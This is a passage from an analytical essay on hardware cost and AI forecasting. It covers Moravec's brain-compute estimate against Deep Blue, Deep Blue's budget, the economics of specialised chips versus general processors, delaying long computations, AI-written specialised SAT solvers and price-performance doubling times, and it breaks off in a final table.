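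Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS is about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, so he took Kasparov's near-equal match with Deep Blue as support for the estimate.

Moravec got the 1/30 after the match by dividing one of his estimates by the other. He had no separate measurement of how efficiently a champion's brain plays chess. The fraction would have been about 1/12 with Hsu's upper figure for Deep Blue and 1/50 with the lower figure from the slides, and either could also have seemed plausible. The comparison would have failed only if a machine that matched Moravec's estimate of a whole brain's power had still lost to Kasparov, and even then he could have blamed the software.

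The main difficulty in making such a forecast before the event is choosing the fraction. Someone using this method in 1985 could have defended anything from a third of the brain (33 million MIPS) to a thousandth (100,000 MIPS). At a two-year doubling time, the forecast dates for those two figures are nearly 17 years apart.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is also uncertain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson et al., 1998), Anders Sandberg compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes and found that the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. That ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS for the brain, which implies that Moravec's estimate was too high, although Sandberg concluded that it was too low. Deep Blue would then have had between one-third and three times Kasparov's brainpower. Sandberg's second method, which counts signals between columns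 of cells in the cortex, gives 10 billion MIPS for the brain and puts Deep Blue's power at about 1/3,000 of Kasparov's.

Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can use two small neurons or one large one for the same resources. He may be right, but the chess result can't settle the question, because anyone who accepts 1/30 after the fact has no obvious reason to reject 1/3,000.

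Robin Hanson had a different worry, which applies to any forecast that starts from computing power. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech recognition and image analysis because they thought computing power was the limit there. They chose problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. For such problems, a hardware budget might leave out the largest expense.

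### What belongs in the budget

A forecaster needs two totals. The first is the cost of the machine that first beats the expert, which includes:

- designing the chip and having it made
- the rest of the staff
- versions that failed
- the hardware of the winning machine
- electricity.

The second is the cost of another copy, which is only the hardware and the electricity. The designers' salaries can go under design or under staff, but counting them in both is an easy mistake.

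ChipTest had no budget. Its parts came from other projects, and Hsu and colleagues valued them at $500 to $1,000. For the chess chip, that figure includes only an estimated unit cost. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for the chip's fabrication. The figure also leaves out the builders' time. Hsu spent six months on the chip, and four students spent up to seven weeks each preparing the machine for its first tournament, about a year's work in total. In his part of the commentary, Moravec assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year. At that rate, the work was worth a hundred times as much as the parts, though students cost far less.

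The $5,000 figure for Deep Thought is the seed money the students received from Hsu's adviser, which may differ from what the machine cost. The money paid for a board with 250 chips, two of them chess processors. The students reused the processor design from ChipTest and again worked without a salary from the project.

| Budget line | ChipTest | Deep Thought | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Parts worth $500 to $1,000 | About $5,000 in seed money | About $0.9 million for 30 processors (estimate); no figure for the chips |
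| Chip design | Six months of Hsu's time | Taken over from ChipTest | Three years, then a major revision |
| Staff | Four students | Four students | About $2.2 million (estimate) |
| Failed versions | Defective at its first tournament | Unstable four- and six-processor versions | Faulty first chips; the machine that lost in 1996 |
| Electricity | No figure | No figure | 480 watts for the chips; no figure for the processors |
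| Total | No figure | No figure | About $5 million (press) |

### What Deep Blue cost

The $5 million total comes from a local newspaper article, *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later*, in *The Journal News*, where Alterio (2007) wrote that the feat cost IBM "about $5 million". The article gives no source or breakdown for the figure, and IBM doesn't appear to have published its own total.

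Workstation prices can be used to check whether $5 million is at least the right order of magnitude. After the match, IBM announced a $29,900 workstation with technology similar to that of its RS/6000 supercomputers, according to The Irish Times' *IBM's `Deep Blue' plans*. Thirty of these would have cost $897,000. Deep Blue's processors would probably have retailed for more, because each had a gigabyte of memory and a connection to a high-speed switch. But IBM didn't have to pay retail prices for its own computers. The retail price also includes only a small share of the design cost, because similar systems were in use at more than 2,800 sites, according to IndustryWeek.

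Salaries probably cost more than the processors. Three people formed the core of the IBM team from about the end of 1989 until the match in May 1997, or roughly 22 person-years of work. At $100,000 a year, that comes to $2.2 million, not counting their manager and the four grandmasters who helped prepare the machine.

Processors and core staff come to about $3.1 million, leaving $1.9 million of Alterio's figure for everything else. The team paid for several rounds of chip fabrication. The first chips arrived in September 1995 with faults, a corrected version followed in January 1996, and the team designed a new chip after losing that year's match. A budget that assumed the first chip would work would have left out most of these rounds.

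The match also had a prize fund of $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. If IBM put up the whole sum, its net cost was the $400,000 that went to Kasparov. That would be a cost of proving that the machine could win, which a buyer of a second machine wouldn't have to pay.

Electricity adds little to the cost. The chips used about a watt each, so all 480 drew less power than a small electric heater. Even if the 30 processors drew 10 kilowatts, running them continuously for a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would have cost about $9,000.

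So $5 million is believable, but these estimates don't confirm it, because the two largest items are a list price for a different computer and an assumed salary. Nobody seems to have published what the chess chips cost to make.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on Moravec's paper, suggested in 1998 that a $20 programmable chip could replace each of Deep Blue's chess chips, so 256 of them would add less than $6,000 to the price of a desktop computer. Deep Blue actually had 480 chess chips, which raises the estimate to $9,600. Clemmensen didn't test whether the design would fit, and the $20 chip may well have been too small. The chess chip's move generator, evaluation function and repetition detector contain about 138,000 logic gates, not counting its memories.

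Mixing these different kinds of cost can produce a nonsensical trend. The best-known cost is for parts in ChipTest's case, a small grant in Deep Thought's and an entire corporate project in Deep Blue's. Dividing each cost by the machine's speed gives about 0.2 cents per position per second for ChipTest, 0.7 cents for Deep Thought and 2.5 cents for Deep Blue. This would suggest that chess computing became more than ten times as expensive in a decade when computers were rapidly getting cheaper.

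A mistake about efficiency also affects the two totals very differently. A planner who expected all of Deep Blue's chips to run at full speed would have budgeted for 80 chips and five processors. At IBM's workstation price, the processors would cost about $150,000 instead of $900,000. The $750,000 underestimate is only 15% of a $5 million project. But the estimated price of a copy would be a sixth of the true price, and with a two-year doubling time, the forecast of when ordinary buyers could afford one would be about five years too early.

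Alterio compared the $5 million cost of the Deep Blue project with the $137.50 price in 2007 of the home version of Deep Fritz, the program that beat Kramnik. The ratio is about 36,000 to one, but it compares a whole research project with one copy of a program and leaves out the computer needed to run it. It is fairer to compare one copy of each system. At list price, Deep Blue's processors, not counting its chess chips, cost about 800 times as much as Deep Fritz and a $1,000 PC combined.

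## Choosing between a specialised chip and waiting for ordinary computers

When Hsu began designing Deep Blue's chess chip in the early 1990s, he could have waited for faster ordinary processors instead. They were improving every year at no cost to chess programmers, and one would eventually search as fast as any chip he could design. Whether the chip was worth building depended on how much faster than ordinary processors it would be and how quickly they would catch up.

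### Where a special chip gains its speed

An ordinary processor has to fetch each instruction from memory and decode it before carrying it out. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* reports that this takes 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple operation such as an addition. A specialised chip performs the same few computations repeatedly, so its designer can build them into the circuitry and avoid most of this overhead.

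The chess chip's move generator is an eight-by-eight grid of circuits, one for each square of the board. According to *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995), the wiring between the squares encodes the rules of chess. Hsu describes how the grid finds a capture in two steps. First, every square that holds one of the moving side's pieces sends signals to the squares that piece attacks. Signals from a rook, bishop or queen pass through empty squares until they meet a piece. Any enemy piece that receives a signal is a possible victim, and the grid picks the most valuable. Second, the victim's square sends out signals as if it held a piece that could move in every possible way. The pieces that could make the capture respond, and the grid picks the least valuable.

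The grid handles all the pieces and their lines of attack at once, while an ordinary program works through them one after another. The grid also tries capturing a queen with a pawn before capturing a pawn with a queen. This tends to put good moves first, which makes alpha-beta pruning more effective.

The chip took about ten clock cycles to search a position. The fastest commercial program on a PC in early 1997 took 500 to 1,300, or 50 to 130 times as many. But the chip's clock ran at 20 to 25 million cycles per second, compared with the PC's 180 million, so the chip searched positions only 7 to 14 times as fast.

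The chip offers a different kind of gain in detecting repeated positions. A player can claim a draw when the same position comes up for the third time, so a program that is winning has to avoid repetition. An ordinary program checks for this with a single look-up in a table. For each of the last 32 positions, the chip instead keeps a count of how many pieces are now on different squares. If the count is zero, the position has repeated.

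This method would be a poor one in software, because the work grows with the number of stored positions and each comparison takes several instructions. In the chip, each step takes only the time a signal needs to pass through a logic gate, which is far shorter than an instruction. The circuit uses about 20,000 gates. It can also detect that a position is about to repeat, which the tables in ordinary programs can't do.

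Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, list four features that make a task suitable for a specialised chip. Many of its calculations can run in parallel, and they follow a predictable pattern, need little data from memory, and work with low-precision numbers. Chess search on Hsu's chip had all four. The chip processes all 64 squares at the same time and takes every position through the same steps. A board fits in 256 bits, and the circuit that controls the search uses 16-bit numbers.

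Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind of specialised chip. The one Thompson and Spanuth examine runs at about a third of the clock rate of an ordinary processor but does more than a hundred times as many calculations per cycle. Its maker, Nvidia, reported that programs suited to GPUs ran between 5 and more than 35 times as fast on them. Databases gain little from specialised chips, according to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*.

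### What a special chip costs

The largest cost is usually the design. In slides from a 2005 talk, Dally (2005) put the cost of developing a custom processor at $5 million to $10 million, and the cost of making each copy at $100 to $200. The full cost of one copy is therefore

cost per copy = design cost / number of copies + manufacturing cost

At the upper figures, a processor costs $1,200 if the maker produces 10,000 copies and $300 if it produces 100,000. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that by 2018 a specialised chip cost about $80 million to develop with the newest manufacturing technology and about $30 million with an older one. They also found that development costs were still rising with each new generation of chips, so $80 million is more likely too low than too high for a leading-edge chip today.

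| Number of copies | Design cost per copy at $10 million | At $30 million | At $80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 (Deep Blue) | $20,800 | $62,500 | $167,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| 100,000 | $100 | $300 | $800 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | $30 | $80 |

Hsu's chip used older technology and must have cost much less than $10 million to design, since the press put the cost of the entire Deep Blue project at $5 million. But even a $1 million design would have added about $2,100 to the cost of each of 480 chips.

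Designing a chip also takes time. Hsu and his colleagues report that the move generator in Deep Thought, which had about 36,000 transistors, took about six months. Deep Blue's chip, with more than a million, took over three years. Hooker (2020) writes in *The Hardware Lottery* that modern chips typically take two to three years to develop, and make economic sense only if people will use them for more than three years.

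A chip is also hard to change. The first version of Deep Blue's chip had no repetition detector, and adding one meant making a new chip, whereas a programmer could have added it to ordinary software in an afternoon. Experiments suggested that the machine would play much better if the chips searched forcing lines more deeply. Hsu thought it too risky to build the software's full method for this into the chip in the time he had, so the 1997 chips used only a simple version.

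He guarded against other mistakes by letting the software change how much weight the chip gave to each feature of a position. The team adjusted these weights between games in the 1997 match. He also left a connection for an outside circuit that could recognise new features, though nobody used it in the match.

Moravec similarly writes that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of a specialised one, but its owner can reprogram it when the task changes, while the owner of the specialised machine has to replace it. Even if the task stays the same, a specialised chip can fail because few people are willing to write software for it. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, whose first major use was in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. They discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was so difficult to program.

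Programmable logic chips, or FPGAs, are a compromise because they are mass-produced but let the buyer set how their circuits connect. Making the chip programmable takes up more than 90% of its silicon, according to Fukushige, Hut and Makino in *High-Performance Special-Purpose Computers in Science*. The FPGAs they tested in the late 1990s could hold a design of 110,000 transistors. Deep Blue's final chip had about 1.5 million, so Clemmensen's idea of replacing it with a $20 programmable chip looks at least several years premature.

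### The head start

If a special chip is A times as fast as an ordinary processor of the same price, and the speed that a given price buys doubles every T years, ordinary processors will catch up after

lead = T × log₂(A)

years. A chip that is eight times as fast is three doublings ahead, or six years if T is two years. This applies when the chip is finished. If the designer estimates A at the start, by comparing the planned chip with processors then on sale, ordinary processors will go on improving during the design, and the design time has to come off the lead. A three-year project that aims for eight times the speed of current processors will have no lead at all on the day it is finished if they double in speed every year.

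Hsu measured the advantage on finished chips. A faulty chip running at 7 to 14% of its normal speed kept pace with the fastest PC program, so a working chip was 7 to 14 times as fast, or 2.8 to 3.8 doublings.

| Doubling time of PC speed | Lead of one chess chip |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 to 3.8 years |
| 18 months | 4.3 to 5.8 years |
| 2 years | 5.7 to 7.7 years |

Moravec estimated that computing power was doubling every year by the late 1990s. At that rate, more than three years of design work gave a single chip a lead of three to four years over ordinary computers. The full machine was further ahead because it had hundreds of chips.

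The lead also depends on what the forecaster compares the chip with. Hsu equated one chip with a computer doing 100 billion instructions per second (100,000 MIPS), about 1,000 times the speed of a 1997 PC, which would imply a lead of ten doublings. In 1995 he, Campbell and Hoane had put the equivalent at only 10,000 MIPS, or 6.6 doublings, because they assumed 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position instead of 40,000. Both figures exaggerate the lead over real PC programs, which didn't imitate the chip step by step.

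Comparing positions per second probably understates the chip's lead over PCs, because the chip evaluated each position better. From the slowed-down chip's ten wins against PC programs, Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger. At the historical rate of about 73 points per doubling, 200 points would add 2.7 doublings to the lead. But the chip kept exploiting the same weaknesses in the programs, some of which the programmers could have fixed without waiting for faster PCs.

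The formula gives the time ordinary computers take to match the specialised one at the same price. A buyer willing to pay more may get the same speed much earlier. In 1995 a group of astrophysicists in Tokyo completed GRAPE-4, a machine with custom chips that calculate the gravitational pull between stars. It cost about $2 million and had a peak speed of about a trillion floating-point operations per second. Fukushige and colleagues say the first general-purpose machine with similar performance, ASCI Red, appeared in late 1997 and cost around $50 million.

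GRAPE-4's lead in speed was therefore about two years. Its lead in price was much longer, because in 1997 the general-purpose machine still cost 25 times as much. If price-performance doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take another seven years. Forecasters need the lead in speed to estimate when a machine will first beat an expert, and the lead in price to estimate when it will be cheap.

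Both leads are calculated on the assumption that nobody improves the special chip. Hsu estimated that a new design in a finer manufacturing process could search 30 million positions per second, 12 to 15 times as many as the 1997 chip. The GRAPE team expected its next machine to be at least 100 times as fast as GRAPE-4. Such a redesign restores the lead, but the maker must pay for design again.

### How many copies make a special chip worthwhile

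A long lead doesn't by itself justify the price of a special chip. Thompson and Spanuth compare two ways of spending the same money over the same period. One buyer pays for a special chip, which stays at the same speed throughout. Another buys a series of ordinary processors, each faster than the last. The better choice is the one that does more computing in total. If ordinary processors improve smoothly by a fraction g per year, the special chip wins over a period of P years when

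A × P > ((1 + g)^P − 1) / ln(1 + g)

The left side is the work done by the specialised chip, and the right side is the work done by the ordinary processors, whose starting speed is set to 1.

Thompson and Spanuth use government price data in which processors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in the early 2000s but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. If a specialised chip costs as much as five years' worth of ordinary processors, it has to be at least 3.1 times as fast as today's ordinary processor to be the better buy at the 48% rate, but only 1.2 times as fast at the 8% rate.

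The number of copies matters because it determines how much of the design cost each buyer has to pay. A chip with few buyers is expensive, so it has to compete with many years of ordinary processors. Slides by Neil Thompson (2020) give the number of copies at which specialising starts to pay:

| Speed advantage | Copies needed when ordinary processors improve 48% a year | Copies needed at 8% a year |
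|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

Slower progress in ordinary processors makes specialised chips much more worthwhile, especially those with a small advantage. By the head-start formula, a twofold advantage lasts 1.8 years if ordinary processors improve by 48% a year, and nine years if they improve by 8%. The buyer has much longer to recover the specialised chip's extra cost, and the design cost can be spread over fewer copies. When progress was fast, even a chip with a hundredfold advantage needed 83,000 copies to justify its design cost.

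Thompson and Spanuth argue that the slowdown in ordinary processors reinforces itself. Users who move to specialised chips stop buying ordinary processors, which leaves manufacturers with less money to improve them and makes specialised chips attractive to still more users. The manufacturers need a large market because a new factory cost about $7 billion in 2017.

By this standard, Deep Blue's chips had no commercial justification. IBM used 480 of them, while Thompson's table requires 83,000 for a chip with a hundredfold advantage when ordinary computers are improving quickly. The table assumes the design costs of a modern chip, either $30 million or $80 million. But even if Deep Blue's chip had cost $5 million to design, as much as the press reported for the whole project, it would still have required about 14,000 copies under the first assumption or 5,000 under the second. Hooker names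 chess as one of the few exceptions in this period, because the prestige of beating a human champion attracted sponsors. IBM wanted one machine that could win by a certain date, and it couldn't get that by waiting for cheaper computing.

In 2013 Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double the capacity of its data centres. Instead, it designed its own chip for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Experts estimated the fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars, and Google claimed a performance gain equal to seven years of Moore's law, the trend behind the rapid improvement of processors. That is about an 11-fold gain if performance doubles every two years. If ordinary processors had improved by only 8% a year from then on, they would have needed more than 30 years to catch up.

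Users may also have to rewrite their software for the new chip. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that this costs $11 per line of code, according to The Next Platform, so rewriting a program of a million lines would cost $11 million. A company that has paid for this has a reason to stay with specialised chips even if ordinary processors start to improve faster again.

### When to delay a long computation

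For a computation that takes years, waiting can be the faster choice even without a special chip. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out in 1999 when this is true. Suppose a computation would take N months on the best computer the budget can buy today, and that the speed available for that budget doubles every 18 months. If the researchers wait s months before buying their computer, they finish after

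s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months. The first term is the wait, and the second is the running time on the faster machine. Waiting one more month saves time overall only if it shortens the running time by more than a month. At first this is true whenever N is greater than 18 / ln 2, or about 26 months. A computation that would take less than 26 months should start at once.

If a computation would take N months on today's computers, and N is more than 26, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, after which the computation always takes 26 months to run. With a one-year wait, a computation that would take 41.2 months today finishes after 38 months, about three months earlier than if it had started immediately. For a ten-year computation, the best wait is 40 months, which reduces the total time from 120 months to 66.

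The threshold is always 1.44 times the doubling time. If performance per dollar improves by 8% a year, the threshold rises to 13 years, so almost any computation should start now. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. People who wait for a faster computer may not get it on time.

A third possibility is to design a specialised chip. The table below gives the number of months until a computation that would take ten years on today's processors finishes, assuming the chip takes three years to design and runs ten times as fast as those processors. Once designed, the chip finishes the computation in one year.

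| Progress of ordinary processors | Start now | Wait for the best moment | Design the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 120 | 51 | 48 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 120 | 66 | 48 |
| Doubling every two years | 120 | 78 | 48 |
| 8% a year | 120 | 120 (no wait helps) | 48 |

The table leaves out the cost of designing the chip. When ordinary computers double in speed every year, the chip finishes only three months before one bought at the best moment, and few people would pay tens of millions of dollars for that. When their speed grows by 8% a year, the chip finishes six years earlier.

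*Computational Asteroseismology* cites the 26-month rule. Its authors had built a specialised parallel computer to study the interiors of stars. By the time they wrote, processors had become four times as fast, and they estimated that a new machine with only 16 processors could match theirs. They describe this as normal for computer hardware, but the old machine had already made a new approach to their research feasible. The delay calculation leaves out the value of getting results early and of what people learn by building a machine.

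The rule also doesn't apply directly to a chess machine, which has to choose a move within minutes. If a processor needs an hour for a search that must finish in three minutes, starting earlier doesn't help. The machine's owner has to wait until processors are fast enough, and the head-start formula gives the length of that wait.

### AI chips in 2025

In AI, the usual choice is now between chips that are all specialised to some degree. Nvidia's GPUs can run many kinds of parallel computation, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are designed more narrowly for neural networks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has estimated the peak performance per dollar of each. The figures below are for the last quarter of 2025, in inflation-adjusted dollars.

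| Chip | Maker | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Price used |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | Sale price |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.76 | Sale price |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.33 | Sale price |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.38 | Procurement cost |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.88 | Procurement cost |

The TPU appears to offer 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Trainium2 1.9 times as much. But the comparison is uneven. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch uses the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. For the chips Google and Amazon design themselves, it uses an estimate of what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. The GB300 would match the TPU if it sold for about 40% of its actual price, and Trainium2 if it sold for just over half. Nvidia's profit margin could therefore account for the whole apparent advantage of the more specialised chips.

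Whether this matters depends on who is buying. When Google decides whether to make its own chips or buy Nvidia's, Nvidia's margin is a cost it can avoid, so the uneven comparison is close to the right one. Google still has to add its design costs, which the procurement figure leaves out. An outside customer has to pay whatever Google charges, and Epoch warns that its figures make Google's and Amazon's chips look better than they are for such a buyer. Neither figure suits a forecaster who wants to know how much faster a specialised design is for the same silicon.

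Design cost hardly matters at this scale. Epoch's quarterly estimates add up to about $10 billion of spending on the TPU v6e from its introduction in 2024 to the end of 2025. An $80 million design would be less than 1% of that, and one that cost ten times as much would be only 8%.

The estimates also show how quickly a lead can shrink. In the third quarter of 2024, the TPU v6e offered about 6.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, then Nvidia's main product. Three quarters later, Nvidia was selling the GB300, and the TPU's advantage over Nvidia's best chip had fallen to 2.5 times. Epoch found that the performance an average dollar bought was doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, even if the 2.5 estimate is accurate, the advantage lasts only about 2.3 years, roughly the time it takes to develop a new chip. A company that wants to stay ahead therefore has to keep designing new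 chips.

These figures are all for peak performance, but real performance depends on software, memory and the connections between chips. Deep Blue achieved about a fifth of its peak, so a system rated two or three times faster than another may not be faster on a real task.

### Specialising the software instead

A designer can also specialise the program without changing the hardware. This used to require skilled programmers for every new task, but AI systems that write code have made it much cheaper. Green, Le Goues and Brown tested this on SAT solving in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026). A SAT solver checks whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuits and software, among many other things.

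The researchers took 189 families of formulas, each with a shared origin, from the Global Benchmark Database, which was built up over more than twenty years of SAT competitions. For each family, they gave a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, 80% of the formulas and asked it to write a fast solver from scratch for that family alone. They tested each solver on the remaining 20%, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising answers. A solver cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half to produce.

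The specialised solvers were on average five times as fast as earlier competition winners counting the time to check their answers, and twelve times as fast without it. They matched or beat the best of four past winners on 64% of the families, so a general solver was still better on about a third. A general solver that combined more than a hundred of the specialised ones won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

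Part of the gain comes from avoiding work, as many of the new solvers do. Hsu's chess chip instead used circuits that very quickly did work a programmer would have avoided. One of the new solvers recognises formulas that encode a puzzle about placing rooks on a chessboard. It can then prove that there is no solution from the fact that the puzzle requires more rooks than the rows can hold.

The solver's low cost makes specialising worthwhile for much smaller amounts of computing. A solver that is five times as fast saves 80% of the computing cost, so a $37 solver pays for itself once the general program would have used about $46 of computing. A chip that cut costs by the same proportion but cost $80 million to design would pay for itself only after $100 million of computing. The solver also takes so little time to design that it keeps almost all of its lead, and it runs on ordinary computers,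 so it gets faster whenever they do.

Green and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where a computer can measure performance and check the answers with little computation. A program can easily check a proposed solution to a SAT formula by inserting the values, and a claim that no solution exists can come with a proof that a separate program verifies. Chess meets only the first condition. Matches show whether a new program is stronger than an old one, but a move normally comes with no proof that it is the best one.

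## Projecting how fast hardware gets cheaper

How long a specialised chip stays ahead depends on how fast ordinary computers get cheaper. Forecasters estimate this rate from price-performance series, which record the speed, price and release date of many machines. In published series, the time for price-performance to double ranges from one year to nearly five. Some of that spread reflects real changes in the pace of progress, but much of it comes from choices about what to measure.

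### How to build a series

The compiler divides each machine's speed by its price, after converting all prices to the dollars of one year, and plots the logarithm of the result against the release date. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot, so the compiler fits a line through the points. If the natural logarithm rises by b per year, then

annual growth = e^b − 1

doubling time = ln 2 / b

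A slope of 0.4, for example, means growth of 49% a year and a doubling time of 1.7 years.

Most series use the peak speed from the maker's specifications, because nobody has run the same test on twenty years of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) cites estimates that training a neural network uses 20 to 70% of a chip's peak speed, and common supercomputing tasks 5 to 20%. A series based on peak speed therefore makes computing look too cheap, though its slope is still right if the share used stays constant. If the share falls, the series overstates how fast computing gets cheaper. For example, if peak speed per dollar doubles five times in ten years while the share used drops from 50% to 25%, real speed per dollar doubles only four times, so its doubling time is 2.5 years instead of two.

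Chips also run faster when they work with shorter, less precise numbers. On average, AI chips are about eight times as fast with 16-bit numbers on their special matrix circuits as with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and Nvidia's H100 is about 15 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the gains from shorter formats equal three to nine years of normal progress. A trend line that switches to a shorter format partway through is therefore steeper than one that keeps the same format. Epoch AI puts the growth of 16-bit speed at 36% a year and treats the matrix circuits as an additional gain. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in one trend line and reports 62% a year. The 62% figure is more useful for a neural network that tolerates coarse numbers, but it is too high for a program that needs precise ones.

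The price can be the cost of buying a chip or of renting one. Some chips are only available for rent, so Epoch's 2023 study converted their rental rates into equivalent purchase prices by assuming a 40% profit margin for the cloud company and a two-year life for the chip. AI Impacts (2017) found that rented computing in 2015 cost around a hundred times as much as computing on one's own hardware, so a series that switched from purchase prices to rental prices without converting them would falsely show a collapse in price-performance.

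Inflation has a smaller effect. Epoch's most recent series grows by 49% a year when adjusted for inflation and by 45% when unadjusted, because the adjustment raises older prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts with the US consumer price index, chosen after some debate because no comprehensive price index exists for AI goods and services. The adjusted prices reflect what else the money could have bought. A forecaster with a budget of $1,000 in a future year's dollars should use the unadjusted rate.

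### Ordinary processors since 1900

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used past trends to predict that machines with the computing power of a human brain would be cheap in the 2020s. His data covered 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. He reported that computing power per dollar doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. He estimated that matching the brain required a million times the power of a 1997 personal computer, or 20 doublings. From 1997, those doublings would take until 2017 at one year each, 2027 at 18 months and 2037 at two years, so his prediction didn't depend on the fastest rate continuing.

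Some of the series that seem to confirm Moravec's reuse his data. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several series and finds that instructions per second per dollar have grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, a doubling time of 1.5 years. Two of the three estimates behind this figure, by the economist William Nordhaus and by Muehlhauser and Rieber, draw heavily on Moravec. The third, by Sandberg and Bostrom, comes from a separate dataset and gives 5.6 years for tenfold growth. The estimate also depends on the unit, since the same dataset gives 7.7 years for floating-point operations, a doubling time of 2.3 years.

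Nordhaus also differs from Moravec about the past, though they used largely the same data. He estimates growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, which is a doubling time of more than 2.6 years, compared with Moravec's two years. Both agree that progress sped up after 1980.

Growth in price-performance then slowed. AI Impacts found in 2015 that price-performance had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years. In 2017 it looked at the cheapest hardware, which by then was GPUs, and found that a tenfold gain was taking 10 to 16 years. As a check, it collected old versions of a web page that ranks GPUs by measured performance per dollar. That measure doubled every 3.7 years, which is a tenfold gain in about 12 years, so the slowdown wasn't just an effect of using peak speeds.

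Computing became two and a half to four times cheaper between 2011 and 2017. A forecaster in 2011 who extended the rate of the previous decades would have expected it to become about 32 times cheaper. AI Impacts notes that the older trends use slightly different measures, which may explain part of the gap.

### Graphics processors since 2006

In 2022 Epoch AI assembled a larger dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in each month, it doubled every 2.95 years, close to the fast end of the AI Impacts range. That makes sense because both estimates are based on the cheapest computing on sale.

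Researchers had used 26 of the GPUs in the dataset for machine learning, and the performance per dollar of these improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years. But with so few chips the interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference from the other GPUs could be due to chance. Epoch also suspected that laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time, which gets them more for their money but can happen only once. Epoch therefore recommended 2.5 years as the underlying doubling time.

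Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT, including Neil Thompson, studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year for 16-bit numbers and 31.3% for 32-bit numbers, doubling every 2.0 and 2.5 years respectively. They used launch prices without adjusting for inflation, so the real rates are somewhat higher. They reject "Huang's law", a much faster rate of progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, because it compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate.

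### Weighting chips by what buyers spend

All these series count a chip that sold a few thousand units as much as one that sold millions. In 2026 Epoch AI published a series that weights chips by sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the total speed of the AI chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

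The calculation covers 24 chips. Speed here means the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same speed. Growth averages 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. This corresponds to a doubling time of 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3.

This average can rise even if no chip gets faster or cheaper. If buyers spend three-quarters of their money on the H100 and a quarter on Nvidia's GB300, which offers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar, the average is 1.33 times the H100's. If they reverse the proportions, it rises to 2.00 times, a gain of 50%. Most of the growth in Epoch's series happened this way. From 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to the H100 and its close relative the H200, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year. It then roughly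 doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Epoch's data cover twelve quarters and only one change of chip generation, to Blackwell, which is little evidence for a long projection. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the early quarters were flat and the later ones rose quickly. By the end of 2025 the change to Blackwell was largely complete, and performance per dollar rose by only 2 or 3% in the final quarter.

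A longer comparison supports the 49%, though. According to Epoch, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. That is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. But the P100 came out a year before Nvidia introduced its matrix circuits, so the comparison includes a large gain that Nvidia can't repeat.

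### How long a thousandfold fall takes

A thousandfold fall in cost, enough to turn a $1 million machine into a $1,000 one, takes just under ten doublings.

| Series | Hardware and measure | Doubling time in years | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1990s | Computers, instructions | 1 | 10 |
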